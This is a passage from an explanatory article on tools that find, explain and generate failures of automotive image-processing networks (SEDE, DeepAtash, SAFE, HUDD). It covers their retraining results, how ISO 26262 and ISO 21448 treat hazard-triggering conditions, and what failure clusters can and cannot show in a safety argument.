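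To test each rule, the researchers generated 500 simulated images that matched it. For 25 of 26 rules, the network was significantly less accurate on these than on random simulated images. But a rule doesn't always mark a failure region, where most inputs fail. On the two head-position networks, accuracy was below 50% for only 6 of the 17 rules. For one rule it was 79.8%, compared with 87.0% on random images.

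SEDE started with 31 clusters. It could not find simulated images for four of them, and for a fifth it found images, but none caused a failure. The researchers suspect that jewellery caused the errors in the fifth cluster, and their simulator can't draw jewellery. SEDE can only describe causes that correspond to a simulator setting.

Images that SEDE generated from its rules also worked well for retraining. Accuracy on real photographs rose by 6.07 percentage points for the network that locates points on a face, and by 4.50 and 18.65 percentage points for the two head-position networks. HUDD, which chose from random simulated images, changed accuracy by −0.11, −5.85 and +9.62 percentage points on the same networks. SEDE's lead is large, but the test photographs for the head-position networks all showed one person. For every method, the researchers retrained three times and kept the version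 that did best on the test photographs, which makes all the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new photographs.

### Generating more failures of a chosen kind

Engineers sometimes know which condition causes failures but have too few examples of it. For instance, users of a digit reader may write much bolder digits than the training set contains. DeepAtash, Zohdinasab's tool for finding failures in one chosen cell of a feature map, can supply more examples.

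DeepAtash scores each input on how many cells away from the target it is, how close the network is to getting it wrong, and how different it is from the inputs already saved. It saves only inputs in the target cell or right next to it. When the archive is full, a new input replaces the worst saved one if it is closer to the target, or if it is equally close to the target and closer to making the network fail. If they are still tied, the input that differs more from the other saved inputs is kept. At the end, DeepAtash discards every input that the network handles correctly.

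Zohdinasab tested DeepAtash with handwritten digits and film reviews on three kinds of target cell: those where earlier inputs usually failed, those where they usually didn't, and those that an earlier search had never reached. It found varied failures in all three settings, so a cell that looks safe on a feature map can still contain failures that a wider search missed. The best version optimized for all three of its search goals at once and measured the difference between inputs in a compressed space learned by another network, instead of comparing pixels or words.

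She then trained the networks further on half of the generated failures and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on inputs with the chosen features rose from 0% to about 99%, and accuracy on the original test data did not fall. Accuracy started at 0% because DeepAtash returns only failures. The 99% may overstate the improvement, because all the starting digits were 5s and all the starting reviews were positive. A network that learned to answer "5" for every digit in the target cell would also pass. The original test set would barely detect this, because the target cells were chosen to be nearly or completely empty. Testing other digits with the same boldness and slant would show whether this happened.

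For driving systems, simulations take too long for this kind of search. A later version, DeepAtash-LR, uses a fast model to predict which roads will cause a failure and simulates only the promising ones.

### What safety standards ask for

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply to IEE's products. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. ISO/PAS 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera system misreads a shadow. ISO published it in 2019 and replaced it in 2022 with a full standard, ISO 21448.

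According to Fahmy and colleagues, the documents require engineers to identify the conditions in which each component could be unsafe, design countermeasures, and show that the unsafe conditions are unlikely to occur. Under ISO/PAS 21448, engineers can set an accuracy target for a network, but meeting it is not enough. They remain liable for dangerous scenarios missing from the test set.

The SEDE paper refers to the ISO/PAS 21448 chapter on hazard-triggering events, the conditions that lead a system to behave dangerously. In an image-processing network, these are often features that failing images share, so a cluster that someone has inspected and named can serve as a candidate triggering event. The engineer then has to estimate how often people will be exposed to it. In Fahmy and colleagues' example, this means estimating how likely a shadow is to cover part of a driver's face while the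 head is turned. This is much easier to estimate from an explicit rule than from a folder of similar images.

Neither paper mentions a requirement about how many different failures a test must find or how diverse they must be. Manufacturers' liability for missing scenarios still gives them an indirect reason to look for varied failures.

### What clusters can support in a safety argument

A list of inspected clusters can show that engineers have found certain dangerous conditions and done something about each. Testing the repaired network on new images of each condition would strengthen this evidence.

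The list can't rule out other dangerous conditions. Attaoui and colleagues wrote down the conditions they expected to cause errors in three networks and checked how many SAFE's clusters covered. Median coverage was 92% for gaze, 64% for drowsiness and 80% for head position, although they conclude that the clusters capture all the possible causes. The drowsiness figure is less worrying than it looks because the missed conditions were gaze angles, which matter little for deciding whether an eye is open. For head position, both SAFE and HUDD missed two extreme poses in which the eyes and the shape of the head are hard to see.

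A cause that produces no test errors can't form a cluster. If a condition occurs in one of every 10,000 images, a random test set of 2,825 images, the size used for head position, has a 75% chance of containing no example. SAFE's retraining step also tends to pass over images that fail for a new reason, because it favours new images close to existing clusters. Attaoui and colleagues accept this limitation because they assume that the test set represents real use.

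The size of a cluster is also a poor measure of its danger. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to it, and how easily they can control it. The number of test errors measures none of these directly, and it depends on how the test images were made. The simulator for IEE's gaze network picks the driver's head angle evenly from a fixed range, so it produces very few images at the far ends, where one eye is barely visible. The network can be accurate on average and still be unreliable when a driver looks to the side, which may be when a warning matters most. Errors at borderline gaze angles may form a large cluster and still be nearly harmless.

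A safety reviewer could also inspect each failure that the clustering discards as noise. For the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, that would have meant checking only 56 test images.
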